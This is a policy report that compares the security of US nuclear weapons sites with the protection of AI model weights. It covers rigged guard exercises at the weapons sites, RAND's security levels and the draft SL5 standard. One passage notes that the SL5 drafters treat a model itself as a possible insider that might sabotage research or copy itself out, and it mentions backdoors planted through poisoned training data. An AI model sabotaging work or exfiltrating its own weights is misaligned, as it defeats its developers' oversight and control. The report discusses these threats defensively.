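DOE required contractors to weigh costs against benefits on a small scale. When inspectors found a fault, the contractor had to write a corrective action plan based on an analysis of the cause, a risk assessment and a cost-benefit analysis.

In May 2003 Nazzaro published a GAO review of how well NNSA enforced this. Auditors visited seven federal site offices in 2002 and randomly selected 43 corrective action plans dating from 1999 to 2002. Fewer than half contained the required analysis of the cause, and fewer than a quarter documented a risk assessment or a cost-benefit analysis.

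In one case, inspectors found that someone might be able to get into a critical building. The contractor disputed the finding but spent about $150,000 on a fix, and the auditors could not tell whether the fix addressed the problem.

NNSA's incentives encouraged this. At four of the six contractor-run sites, it judged corrective work mainly by whether contractors finished on schedule, and at the other two it did not measure the work. DOE inspectors had seen the effect of schedule-based targets at one site in 1999, where 27 of 50 plans misjudged the cause of the problem and 15 proposed fixes that were unlikely to work.

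Better analysis could help fix recurring security problems. The convoy office, for example, had repeated trouble with how its staff checked vehicles for hidden explosives. A new process for finding causes showed that three of its facilities were interpreting the procedure differently. After they agreed on one version, inspectors did not report the problem again.

The GAO review also criticised federal oversight. Three of the seven offices still had a team of experts survey the whole security programme each year, as DOE required. The other four relied on their own staff to check parts of it during the year. A typical office needed 10 to 14 security staff, but five of the offices had or expected two to six vacancies each.

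NNSA replied that the year-round checks were just as comprehensive, but it had given the offices no guidance to ensure that they were. It accepted the criticism of the corrective action plans and sent out new instructions that let a contractor skip an analysis if it recorded why. NNSA also complained that GAO had found its sites to be at risk. Nazzaro answered that the review had not assessed how secure the sites were. The review is therefore weak evidence about whether they could withstand an attack, though it is good evidence that contractors spent money without comparing costs and benefits.

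In 2007, after the review, NNSA still could not show that it was meeting all its security objectives at every site, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. GAO published a follow-up on NNSA's management that year, and the agency generally agreed with it.

### How realistic are the mock attacks?

The most detailed public criticism of the exercises comes from *Independent NNSA Security Review* (Mies, 2005), which NNSA commissioned. Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led a small team that visited the laboratories, the main plants and headquarters, interviewed people there, and read earlier studies and the sites' own assessments. The published version has passages blacked out and rarely names the site that made a particular mistake, so outsiders cannot check most of the examples or tell how common the mistakes were.

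Almost every fault that Mies described would make a site look safer than it was:

- Some sites practised the exact scenario a few days before the exercise.
- Some filled the defending team with volunteers on overtime, who tended to be the best officers.
- Most used their own guards as the attackers. One site refused to use a team from the military's special operations forces because it thought they did not play fair.
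- One site cited a training exercise as evidence of low risk and left out more demanding exercises that may have gone badly.
- Some sites counted planned security upgrades as if they were already working.

The computer simulations had similar problems. One site used a fence to represent a wall in its model, which let the simulated guards shoot attackers who would really have been behind cover. Another made each attacker cut a separate hole instead of following the first one through, which slowed the attack.

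Sites also gave their equipment tests it could hardly fail. Staff waved a hand in front of a motion sensor to see whether the alarm sounded, but almost never tried to trick the sensor. One site assumed that its perimeter would detect 90% of intruders, although the perimeter produced 800 to 900 false and nuisance alarms a month.

Even exercises run honestly give limited information because there are so few of them. At the time, DOE required one a quarter at each site. A force that would win only 47% of its battles would still win all four of a year's exercises about one time in 20. Mies compared a site with 50 targets to one with two, both under this rule. The site with 50 would need more than 12 years to test each target once.

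Contractors had a reason to avoid hard security exercises, because NNSA could count a defeat against them when it judged their performance. Mies wanted NNSA to keep exercise results out of those judgements and copy Mighty Guardian, a Pentagon programme in which expert attackers choose their own tactics. People hide failures that cost them money, which is also a reason for leniency towards staff who report lost disks. But if a contractor loses no money when it fails an exercise, NNSA needs some other way to make it fix the weakness.

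The best-documented case of a compromised security test is the one at Y-12 on 26 June 2003. The test was meant to collect realistic data for the plant's security plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reported that the guards defeated all four mock attacks, although computer models had predicted that they would not. The Inspector General called the results "tainted and unreliable" because two members of the guard force had seen the simulations beforehand. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New* quotes him on earlier tests, in which guards had reportedly learned which building and wall the attackers would target and whether there would be a diversion.

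The Inspector General's evidence for 2003 is strong because he established who had seen what, but his evidence for earlier years is mostly testimony. It is unclear how well the guards would have done without the leak. POGO's *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test* cites unnamed witnesses who called the results of a later exercise "pretty ugly", but DOE has not published the results.

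A similar conflict of interest arose over the written test that an inspector found in a patrol car at Y-12 in 2012. Headquarters inspectors had sent the test to a federal official at the plant for review. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that he did not think it was his job to comment on it, and that a senior security manager at the contractor reviewed it instead. The guard company said its employees had meant no harm when they passed the questions around. NNSA denied that its reliance on contractors to oversee themselves had contributed to the problem, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

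DOE has fixed some of the problems with exercises. In March 2006, according to GAO, it began requiring individual officers to take part and sites to track their participation. That makes it harder for sites to field only their best officers. But DOE's 2026 order leaves the testing of guards to each site's plan, so the differences between sites that Mies criticised could persist.

### How many guards, and how much old equipment?

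NNSA had about 2,400 guards when Mies wrote, and no common method for deciding how many each site needed. Some sites used computer simulations, others small drills, and very few ran full exercises with different numbers of defenders. Some hired more guards after a bad inspection and cut back after a good one. All but one site said it had enough guards. At one site, managers had cut the force so far that all test projects had to stop for lack of guards.

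Security budgets were also poorly tied to need. Some sites requested large increases to meet the 2003 threat standard, while others based their requests on the budget they expected. Headquarters did not validate the contractors' estimates for FY2003 or FY2004, when NNSA spent about $1.1bn on security at the weapons sites. The amount spent is therefore a poor guide to how much protection the sites needed.

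Contracts gave guard companies a reason to keep their forces large, because their revenue depended mostly on how many officers the site required. New technology that replaced guards, or the removal of nuclear material, would shrink their business. Putting the company that runs the whole site in charge of the guards, as NNSA did at Y-12 after the break-in, weakens that incentive because guards are only a small part of its contract.

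Slow background checks added to the cost because sites paid recruits who could not yet stand guard and paid overtime to the officers who covered for them. A Q clearance took more than a year on average, and approval for the most sensitive posts took another three months. In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some guards employed by Wackenhut, the company that then protected Y-12, had worked more than the 60 hours a week that DOE considered safe. Some had signed for refresher training they never received. Wackenhut replied that hours of training were a poor measure of quality and that its officers met DOE's minimum qualifications.

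NNSA now has over 2,200 security officers, only slightly fewer than in 2005, although Sandia and Livermore have since given up their Category I material. The two counts may not cover the same sites, and the assumed attackers have changed several times, so the comparison cannot show whether there are too many or too few guards.

Old equipment also increases the number of guards a site needs, because officers have to stand in for broken sensors and cameras. A key camera at Y-12 was out of service for six months before the break-in, and staffing one extra post for that long costs about $750,000 at the current average. NNSA faced the same problem on a larger scale when it tried to meet the 2003 threat standard. It fell behind on permanent improvements, including new technology, and relied on more expensive temporary measures, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear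 Security Administration's Implementation of the 2003 Design Basis Threat* (2005). NNSA had not fully evaluated whether the permanent improvements or the temporary measures would work.

Mies found several sites rebuilding their perimeters at the same time without sharing designs. Caerus, the new alarm system, should reduce this duplication. NNSA is also spending more on physical security systems, but what the money achieves depends on how much equipment is overdue for replacement.

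### Too much paperwork or too little protection?

Mies blamed part of the problem on an "over-reliance on a compliance-based approach", in which staff without enough training or experience relied on checklists and lost sight of what the rules were for. But he also complained that DOE's rules left too much to interpretation. He mostly wanted clearer common standards and harder tests, which might not have been cheaper.

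Congress took up the wider issue of management in the FY2013 defence act, which created an advisory panel led by Mies and Norman Augustine, a former chairman of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The panel reported in 2014. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, told a House committee that the panel had made 19 main recommendations in five areas. It concluded that NNSA's semi-autonomous status had not worked as Congress intended, and it wanted the Energy Secretary to take direct responsibility for the weapons work again. It also thought that officials wasted money by checking contractors one transaction at a time. This supports critics who see too much bureaucracy, but the panel studied how the government runs the weapons complex and did not measure how well the sites could resist an attack.

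POGO argues that the sites are underprotected and that officials have punished people who said so. Its *Championing Responsible National Security Policy* describes a DOE employee whose security clearance was suspended after he faxed two unclassified Inspector General reports to newspapers. POGO relies heavily on unnamed insiders. That is understandable when the results are classified and speaking out can end a career, but outsiders have to take many of its claims on trust.

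NNSA told its critics that it had already fixed much of what they described. In September 2005, 17 months after receiving a draft of Mies's report, it said it had carried out 70% of his 115 recommendations (NNSA 2005). Its administrator, Linton Brooks, accepted several of the criticisms but said security had "greatly improved" since he asked for the review, according to NNSA. Brooks fairly pointed out that a report published in 2005 described conditions from a year or more earlier. But the percentage of recommendations completed is itself a compliance measure that counts a new training course the same as a realistic mock attack, and NNSA offered no test results to show that security had improved.

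On the public evidence, POGO's case is stronger than NNSA's. The known faults in the exercises nearly all favoured the defenders, so the real level of protection was probably lower than the official ratings. A bigger budget was not necessarily the answer. Mies found that one site had improved its security at little or no cost by closing a road to the public, and another by permanently shutting a gate, and that other sites had probably never heard about either change.

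## How are AI model weights protected, at companies and at Los Alamos?

AI companies protect the weights of their most advanced models mainly with encryption, access limits and monitoring. A task force that includes some of their security staff hopes that by 2028 or 2029 companies will be able to stop the most capable states from stealing weights. In 2025 OpenAI took the weights of one model to Los Alamos, where the model now runs on a classified network.

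### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, cites estimates of $78m to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200m for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for processing about 16 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words.

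Someone who copies a model's weights skips the training, the data collection and much of the research. They still need computers to run the model, and they need its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, which they may be able to infer from the weights. They can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

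A thief can copy model weights, like a warhead drawing, and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Guards at a weapons site can chase thieves and retake stolen plutonium, but a company cannot take back weights that someone has copied abroad.

A weapons site can also keep plutonium away from almost everyone. An AI company earns money by letting customers use its model over the internet, so the model has to stay reachable. Customers need only the model's answers, though, and answers are tiny compared with the weights, which take up terabytes. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes:

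- At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes.
- At 1 megabit a second, copying them would take about 185 days, although the same connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of answers a second.

These speeds are invented. A service with a hundred times as much traffic would need a limit of 100 megabits a second, and copying the weights would then take less than two days. A speed limit also does little against distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. RAND suggests restricting how many questions each account can ask.

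### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in or a military takeover. The experts helped score how feasible each method was, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for five classes of attacker, one for each security level. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks.

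Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND defined the attackers for all five levels. The SL5 measures in the table come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, basic encryption, access logs |
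| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect data while processing it |
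| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections, shielded rooms, a two-person rule |

The step from SL2 to SL3 may be the largest for a company, because SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level, and the known classified losses at the weapons laboratories also came from people with access. Defending against insiders means giving fewer employees access to the weights and monitoring those who still have it, which slows research.

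The higher security levels are less reliable. Experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed about states, especially their supply of unknown software flaws and their ability to read secrets from a machine's stray signals. National security specialists told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on publicly known attacks would understate what states can do.

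### What the first SL5 standard adds

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published the draft standard in March 2026. Security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators contributed. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

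Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1bn. To stop it, they propose a network isolated from all outside networks, including the internet. The computers on it that handle weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to a single building. Only tested, cryptographically signed code can run there, so researchers cannot write and run programs interactively inside an enclave. A physical limit restricts how much data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks or similar media.

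These rules would make it hard to train one model across several sites, since the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. The drafters concede that such training may be infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they mention that sites could exchange their results once a day on physical media. They also ask outside experts whether any long-distance connection can be secure against attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

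The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets, with interlocking doors and shielding against escaping radio signals. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter unescorted, and at least two would always have to be present. This resembles the weapons laboratories' Human Reliability Program, but federal investigators vet the laboratories' staff, and a private company has less power to investigate someone's past. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough.

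They also want chips that keep weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot read them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and chip makers' security plans generally do not cover physical attacks. Because new chip features take years to develop, AI companies would have to press manufacturers for them well before they need SL5.

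The draft mostly avoids the problem of serving paying customers. It focuses mainly on a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is valuable because it helps build the next one. Such a company can disconnect the model from the internet and still benefit from it. A company that wanted to sell the same model online would need another arrangement.

The drafters also treat the model itself as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Limits on outgoing data and unapproved code should hinder a model as well as a spy, but the first version has no measures aimed specifically at this threat. There is also no reliable way to detect malicious material hidden in training data. The drafters require companies to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but they acknowledge that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

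Under the six-month activation plan, if a company begins to activate SL5 only after discovering that a model is dangerous, a state has up to six months to steal the weights, and the company cannot recover a stolen copy by improving security later.

### A national effort to reach SL5

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has published a proposal for a government-led national "sprint" towards SL5 over two to three years. Its writers had also worked on RAND's report, so their support for RAND's security levels is not independent. The White House would coordinate the work, and the Defense and Energy Departments, the National Security Agency and others would carry it out.

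The proposal begins with a feasibility study of a highly secure data centre. The government would next build small prototypes that could run finished models but not train them from scratch. It would then join companies to build full-scale SL5 sites, which it would own and run through partnerships "similar to DOE national laboratories". IFP estimates that the full-scale sites would need "tens of billions" in funding, but gives no breakdown and no total for the rest of the programme.

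Other parts of the plan cost less to start. Government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Some AI company employees would get security clearances so that officials could warn them about specific threats.

IFP accepts that companies have strong reasons to protect their own property, but argues that government should help because companies bear only part of the damage from a breach. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that spent heavily on security would also lose ground to rivals that did not. These arguments support rules or subsidies for the whole industry, but IFP mainly proposes developing tools now and deciding later whether to use them. That avoids slowing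 research now, but the tools provide no protection until someone adopts them.

### Where the developers stand

Neither Thiergart and colleagues nor IFP describes a company that has reached SL5. IFP concludes that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a high-priority operation by a highly capable state.

Evidence about the lower levels is thinner. IFP criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This criticism predates both companies' 2026 documents, so it is a poor guide to their present plans. It also concerned what the companies had promised, and their actual defences could have been better or worse.

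A company's claim to have reached a particular level would be hard to check. RAND offered its levels as guidance, not as a compliance regime, and companies have good reason to keep details of their defences private. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the task force notes that this does not mean they endorse all of it.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company would work with Microsoft, and scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the machine. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers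 with security clearances would review selected uses.

The only detailed account of how the weights travelled comes from the journalist Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026. His Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3. Keating does not name his source for this, and the laboratory's August 2025 announcement does not mention the journey. But the account fits his report that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. The delivery he describes also resembles the SL5 draft's requirement that large transfers of weights go by encrypted physical media.

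Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Keating dates the move to August, but *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described it as already under way in May. None of these accounts identifies the network. Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. The planned work includes studying how plutonium ages.

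Moving Venado cut off some unclassified scientific projects that had been using it, according to Keating, and this was one big reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers for summer 2026. One was for weapons research and the other for less sensitive work.

The classified network does more to protect the laboratories' secrets than to protect OpenAI's weights. Scientists can put weapons data into o3 without sending it to a company's servers. But OpenAI had its own copies of o3, which it was offering to ordinary customers, and a thief would choose whichever copy was easiest to reach. RAND includes targeting less secure copies among its 38 methods of attack. Guarding the copy at Los Alamos therefore did little to stop someone from stealing o3 unless OpenAI guarded the others as well.

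### Later work with AI at the laboratories

OpenAI's involvement with the laboratories has since widened. Late in 2025 DOE announced the Genesis Mission, a $320m programme to speed up science with AI. OpenAI and Livermore's director of AI then publicly discussed the company's partnership under the programme. The partnership does not necessarily mean that OpenAI has delivered weights to any machine besides Venado.

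The laboratories are also training their own model, because commercial ones often answer questions about nuclear weapons work poorly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built together without exchanging their data. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own data and sends only the updated weights to the others. Software averages the three sets and returns the result for another round of training.

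AI companies try to keep weights in one place, while the three laboratories send them between sites so that the data can stay where it is. NNSA wants to train models on classified data in this way. Weights can retain traces of their training data, so the laboratories would have to guard these weights as secrets too. Under the SL5 draft, weights too large for the limit on outgoing data would have to be carried between sites on physical media after every round of training. The laboratories instead have a single agreement that covers data management and weight transfers.

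## Do the laboratories' security budgets fit as a yardstick for model weights?

The laboratories' budgets are a fair guide to the kinds of protection that model weights need, but a poor guide to how much an AI developer should spend. About a third of NNSA's spending on physical security and cybersecurity pays for work that a developer also has to do, such as vetting staff and defending networks. Most of the rest pays for guards, fences and sensors. The budget also leaves out the slowdown in research, which is the drawback of security that worries developers most.

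### Who makes the comparison, and why

The comparison comes up in calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI", a government programme on the scale of the one that built the first atomic bombs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) discussed the security such a project would need, starting from wartime Los Alamos. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any intellectual work.) Los Alamos staff lived on site, could not discuss their work at home and had to report contact with people outside their usual circle. The Institute for Progress's plan for government-owned AI sites, run much like DOE's laboratories, rests on the same comparison.

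The best argument for the yardstick is that AI projects and the weapons laboratories face similar attackers. According to AI Frontiers, a capable state could attack an AI project in several ways at once, with hackers probing its networks, spies recruiting staff at every level, and other agents tampering with hardware before it arrived. The weapons laboratories have dealt with foreign recruiters and hackers for decades.

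Insiders are a problem for both the laboratories and AI companies. Anne Neuberger became the National Security Agency's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files. She told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted staff could be a threat. It began to monitor staff for unusual behaviour and to require two people to approve sensitive actions.

It is harder to show that the stakes are similar. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note that there is little precedent for a security failure at a private AI company causing great public harm. They conclude that policy may depend on how officials perceive the risk.

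The laboratories' long experience is also weaker evidence than it looks. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* cites nuclear weapons as a security success, arguing that they have stayed safe even though the military must be able to use them at any time. ("Security doomer" is his half-joking name for people who think companies can't stop states from stealing AI systems, or can't do so at a bearable cost.) But if attempts are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of how well the defences work. Model weights are also information rather than objects, and the government's record with warhead information is worse. China obtained classified data on US warheads, and investigators never established where the leak was.

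### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Model weights fall somewhere between plutonium and a warhead drawing, because a thief can copy them but a company can slow the copying. Access to weights is also easier to restrict than access to warhead designs, because designers have to read the designs they work on. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies would not require reading the full weights of the best model. Staff can send the model questions and get answers while the weights stay on a server.

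Guards account for 42% of NNSA's combined spending on physical security and cybersecurity, because a thief has to reach plutonium in person. But someone stealing weights over a network may never come near the building. Brundage still wants armed guards at data centres that hold the most sensitive weights, and several people watching anyone who approaches the chips. He sees this as a backup in case the chips' own protections fail.

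DOE's method of planning for a specified attacker applies to model weights better than its guard force does. For SL3, RAND assumes about ten people working for several months with up to $1m, and for SL4 an operation equivalent to 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10m. DOE keeps its own figures for attackers secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lowered them to fit the budget. If a company publishes the RAND level it is aiming for, outsiders can at least see when it lowers its target.

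The laboratories can rely on classification law and federal vetting, which AI companies lack. Brundage thinks requiring a clearance for everyone at a leading AI company would be unworkable because too many essential staff are not US citizens. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers.

Mitch and colleagues suggest two narrower options. The government could extend clearances to citizens in sensitive jobs at AI companies, even without a federal contract. Or it could check people for ties to foreign intelligence services and let the company decide what to do with the result. The second option could cover foreign nationals, but it would need new legal authority. Both options would add work for an agency that already has a backlog of investigations. Such screening can also wrongly flag people because of outdated records, and it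 may miss someone who steals for money.

The number of people who would need vetting depends on how well a company confines its weights. Nevo said the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. If so, a company could avoid vetting most of its researchers.

A bigger difference is that AI companies let customers use their models over the internet, while nobody outside the government pays for access to warhead designs. AI Frontiers reported that researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries through its ordinary commercial interface.

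The laboratories also get their security money from Congress, while a company pays for its own security and competes with rivals that may spend less. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies may underinvest in security if they believe their competitors are doing so. Brundage adds that a theft might never become public, so the company's reputation would not suffer. The laboratories had a weaker incentive to underinvest before FY2001, when extra guards meant less money for research.

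Finally, AI research moves faster than most weapons work, and Brundage contrasts it with keeping a well-defined, decades-old weapon system working. If a company divides its work into sealed compartments, fewer people can spot a mistake or suggest an improvement. Writing in early 2025, he judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company could lose its lead after even a modest delay.

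### How much of the budget carries over

The table sorts FY2026 spending by how directly it applies to model weights. The last column shows what each share would come to for a hypothetical developer that spends $20bn a year.

| What counts | NNSA spending, $m | Share of Weapons Activities | Same share of $20bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security, personnel security and cybersecurity | 513.4 | 2.5% | $0.5bn |
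| The above, plus physical security systems | 748.8 | 3.7% | $0.7bn |
| The above, plus guards, material accounting, and operations and planning | 1,602.0 | 7.9% | $1.6bn |

The 2.5% figure is the closest match, but it leaves out some work a developer would need, such as the security plans and vulnerability assessments in the operations and planning line. Adding that line to the first row would raise the share to 3.1%, or about $0.6bn for the developer. Counterintelligence is missing from every row because DOE's budget for it is secret. Some of the spending on physical systems goes to items such as explosive-detection dogs, which do little to protect data.

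The bigger problem is using a percentage at all. NNSA's FY2027 request would raise spending on the three items in the first row by 16%, to $594.9m, but their share of Weapons Activities would fall from 2.5% to 2.2% because the account as a whole would grow by 35%. A developer that copied the percentage would cut its security budget from about $504m to $434m while NNSA increased its own.

Percentages are also misleading when security costs are fixed. A shielded room, a monitoring team and an isolated network cost about the same however much the company spends on chips. If the necessary protection cost $400m a year, that would be 8% of a $5bn budget, 2% of a $20bn budget and 0.8% of a $50bn budget. Likewise, DOE plans to increase plutonium spending at Los Alamos much faster than security spending there.

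NNSA's budget also doesn't show how much its security rules delay research. For an AI company, that delay could be the largest cost. If security slowed the $20bn developer's work by 5%, the lost output would be worth about $1bn a year, twice the lowest estimate in the table. The 5% is an illustration, because nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown.

### Los Alamos or Livermore?

A developer could use Los Alamos, which has Category I material, as its yardstick, or one of the two laboratories that gave up their Category I material. The next table adds each laboratory's combined funding for cybersecurity and information technology to its main security budget for FY2026. The totals are somewhat too high because they include ordinary computing.

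| Laboratory | Category I material | Main security budget, $m | Cybersecurity and IT, $m | Total, $m | Share of DOE funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Yes | 156.3 | 40.8 | 197.1 | 3.8% |
| Livermore | No | 100.6 | 84.4 | 185.0 | 7.0% |
| Sandia | No | 95.2 | 63.0 | 158.2 | 4.9% |

Los Alamos looks the cheapest of the three laboratories to protect as a percentage, although it has the most dangerous material. In dollars the three are close together, at $160m to $200m for a large research site with valuable secrets. A developer using the laboratories as a yardstick would do better to start with these amounts and adjust them for its own size and number of sites.

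Livermore and Sandia are the better comparisons for most of an AI company. Their security spending goes mainly to secrets, staff and networks, and many of their employees do work that has little to do with the most sensitive material.

Los Alamos is a better model for the few rooms where weights would be unencrypted or where staff could copy them. Its plutonium pit building, PF-4, depends on vetted staff and strict control of entry, as do the enclaves in the SL5 draft standard.

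NNSA expected to save the equivalent of $46m to $58m a year in 2026 dollars by removing Livermore's Category I material, which gives a rough price for that extra layer. If a guarded data centre cost about $50m a year more than an ordinary one, a single centre would add 0.25% to the $20bn developer's costs. Ten centres would add 2.5%, as much as the first row of the earlier table. An AI company could keep its best weights at fewer sites, as NNSA did with plutonium, but it might then have less computing power to serve customers.

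### Can a company stop a determined state?

Brundage rejects the pessimists' view but calls it reasonable and sets out the case for it. Attackers have many possible ways in and need only one to work. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Israel and the United States used Stuxnet, an attack that reportedly cost around $1bn, to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had worked hard to protect. AI companies also rely on software and hardware from many suppliers, and staff who move to a rival take what they know with them.

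The pessimists also argue that security could do a company more harm than theft would. If it halved the speed of research or drove researchers to a competitor, the company could lose the lead it was trying to protect. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

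Brundage's answer is to protect only the weights of the most important models, rather than every system or secret. He wants hardware and software at both ends of each data centre cable to let through only approved kinds of traffic, and several people to approve any transfer of weights. Governments and companies could share the cost of developing these tools, which would reduce the penalty for any one company that adopted them. The aim is to make stealing a model much more expensive than building one.

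That aim becomes harder to meet as models become more valuable. Brundage expects training runs to cost more than Stuxnet did soon, if they don't already, and takes this as a reason to protect weights. A state that would have to spend $5bn to train a comparable model could justify spending $1bn to steal one, so defences that deter thieves today may not deter them in a few years.

The two sides are furthest apart on models connected to the internet. Nevo told AI Frontiers in April 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. He contrasted this with cryptography, where decades of testing have shown that a key can sign or decrypt 100 million messages without leaking. Brundage sees cryptography as a hopeful example, because companies routinely protect keys worth billions of dollars while the public relies on those keys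 to shop and send email.

Nevo's reading of the example is more convincing for now. A secret key is tiny and does one well-understood job, while a model's weights fill many chips and must produce almost any kind of answer. Brundage himself wrote that the available chip features for encrypting data during use did not yet work at the scale of commercial models. His case is stronger for a model kept off the internet, like OpenAI's o3 on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer.

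### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A thief might also want a company's training techniques. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's five levels to these techniques. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

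Techniques are harder to contain because many fit into a short conversation. With the help of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal them. Six were not on RAND's list, including looking over someone's shoulder, questioning former employees and drawing secrets out of people in casual talk. The experts worried most about human spying. They rated some simple methods, such as using exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs.

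The two lowest levels consist mostly of good ordinary practice. A company at the third level would formally classify documents, divide research into compartments and monitor staff for signs of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. Staff at the fifth level would need clearances or equivalent vetting, could not work remotely and would face travel restrictions and possibly on-site housing. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Wartime Los Alamos housed its staff on site, but today's weapons laboratories do not, so a housing requirement would go beyond their current practice.

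The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed about the top ones. Several with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential for defending against states. Neither side disputed that the strictest measures would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify them.

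The weapons laboratories are a better comparison for these techniques than for model weights, because warhead designers also carry secrets in their heads. The laboratories' experience is not encouraging, since clearances did not stop Wen Ho Lee from copying weapons codes, and polygraph screening would have flagged far more loyal employees than spies.

Brundage thinks protecting a large fraction of such secrets would cost too much. He argues that they are useful only to someone with enough computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that a stolen technique is worth less to a thief without chips, data and engineers, but point out that the thief could sell it. They let a company choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its techniques.

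### Would rules from the nuclear industry help?

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in the security rules for industries such as chemicals, electricity and health care. Their nuclear example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing of commercial power plants, which private companies own and run for profit. In that respect, these plants resemble AI developers more than the government-owned weapons laboratories do.

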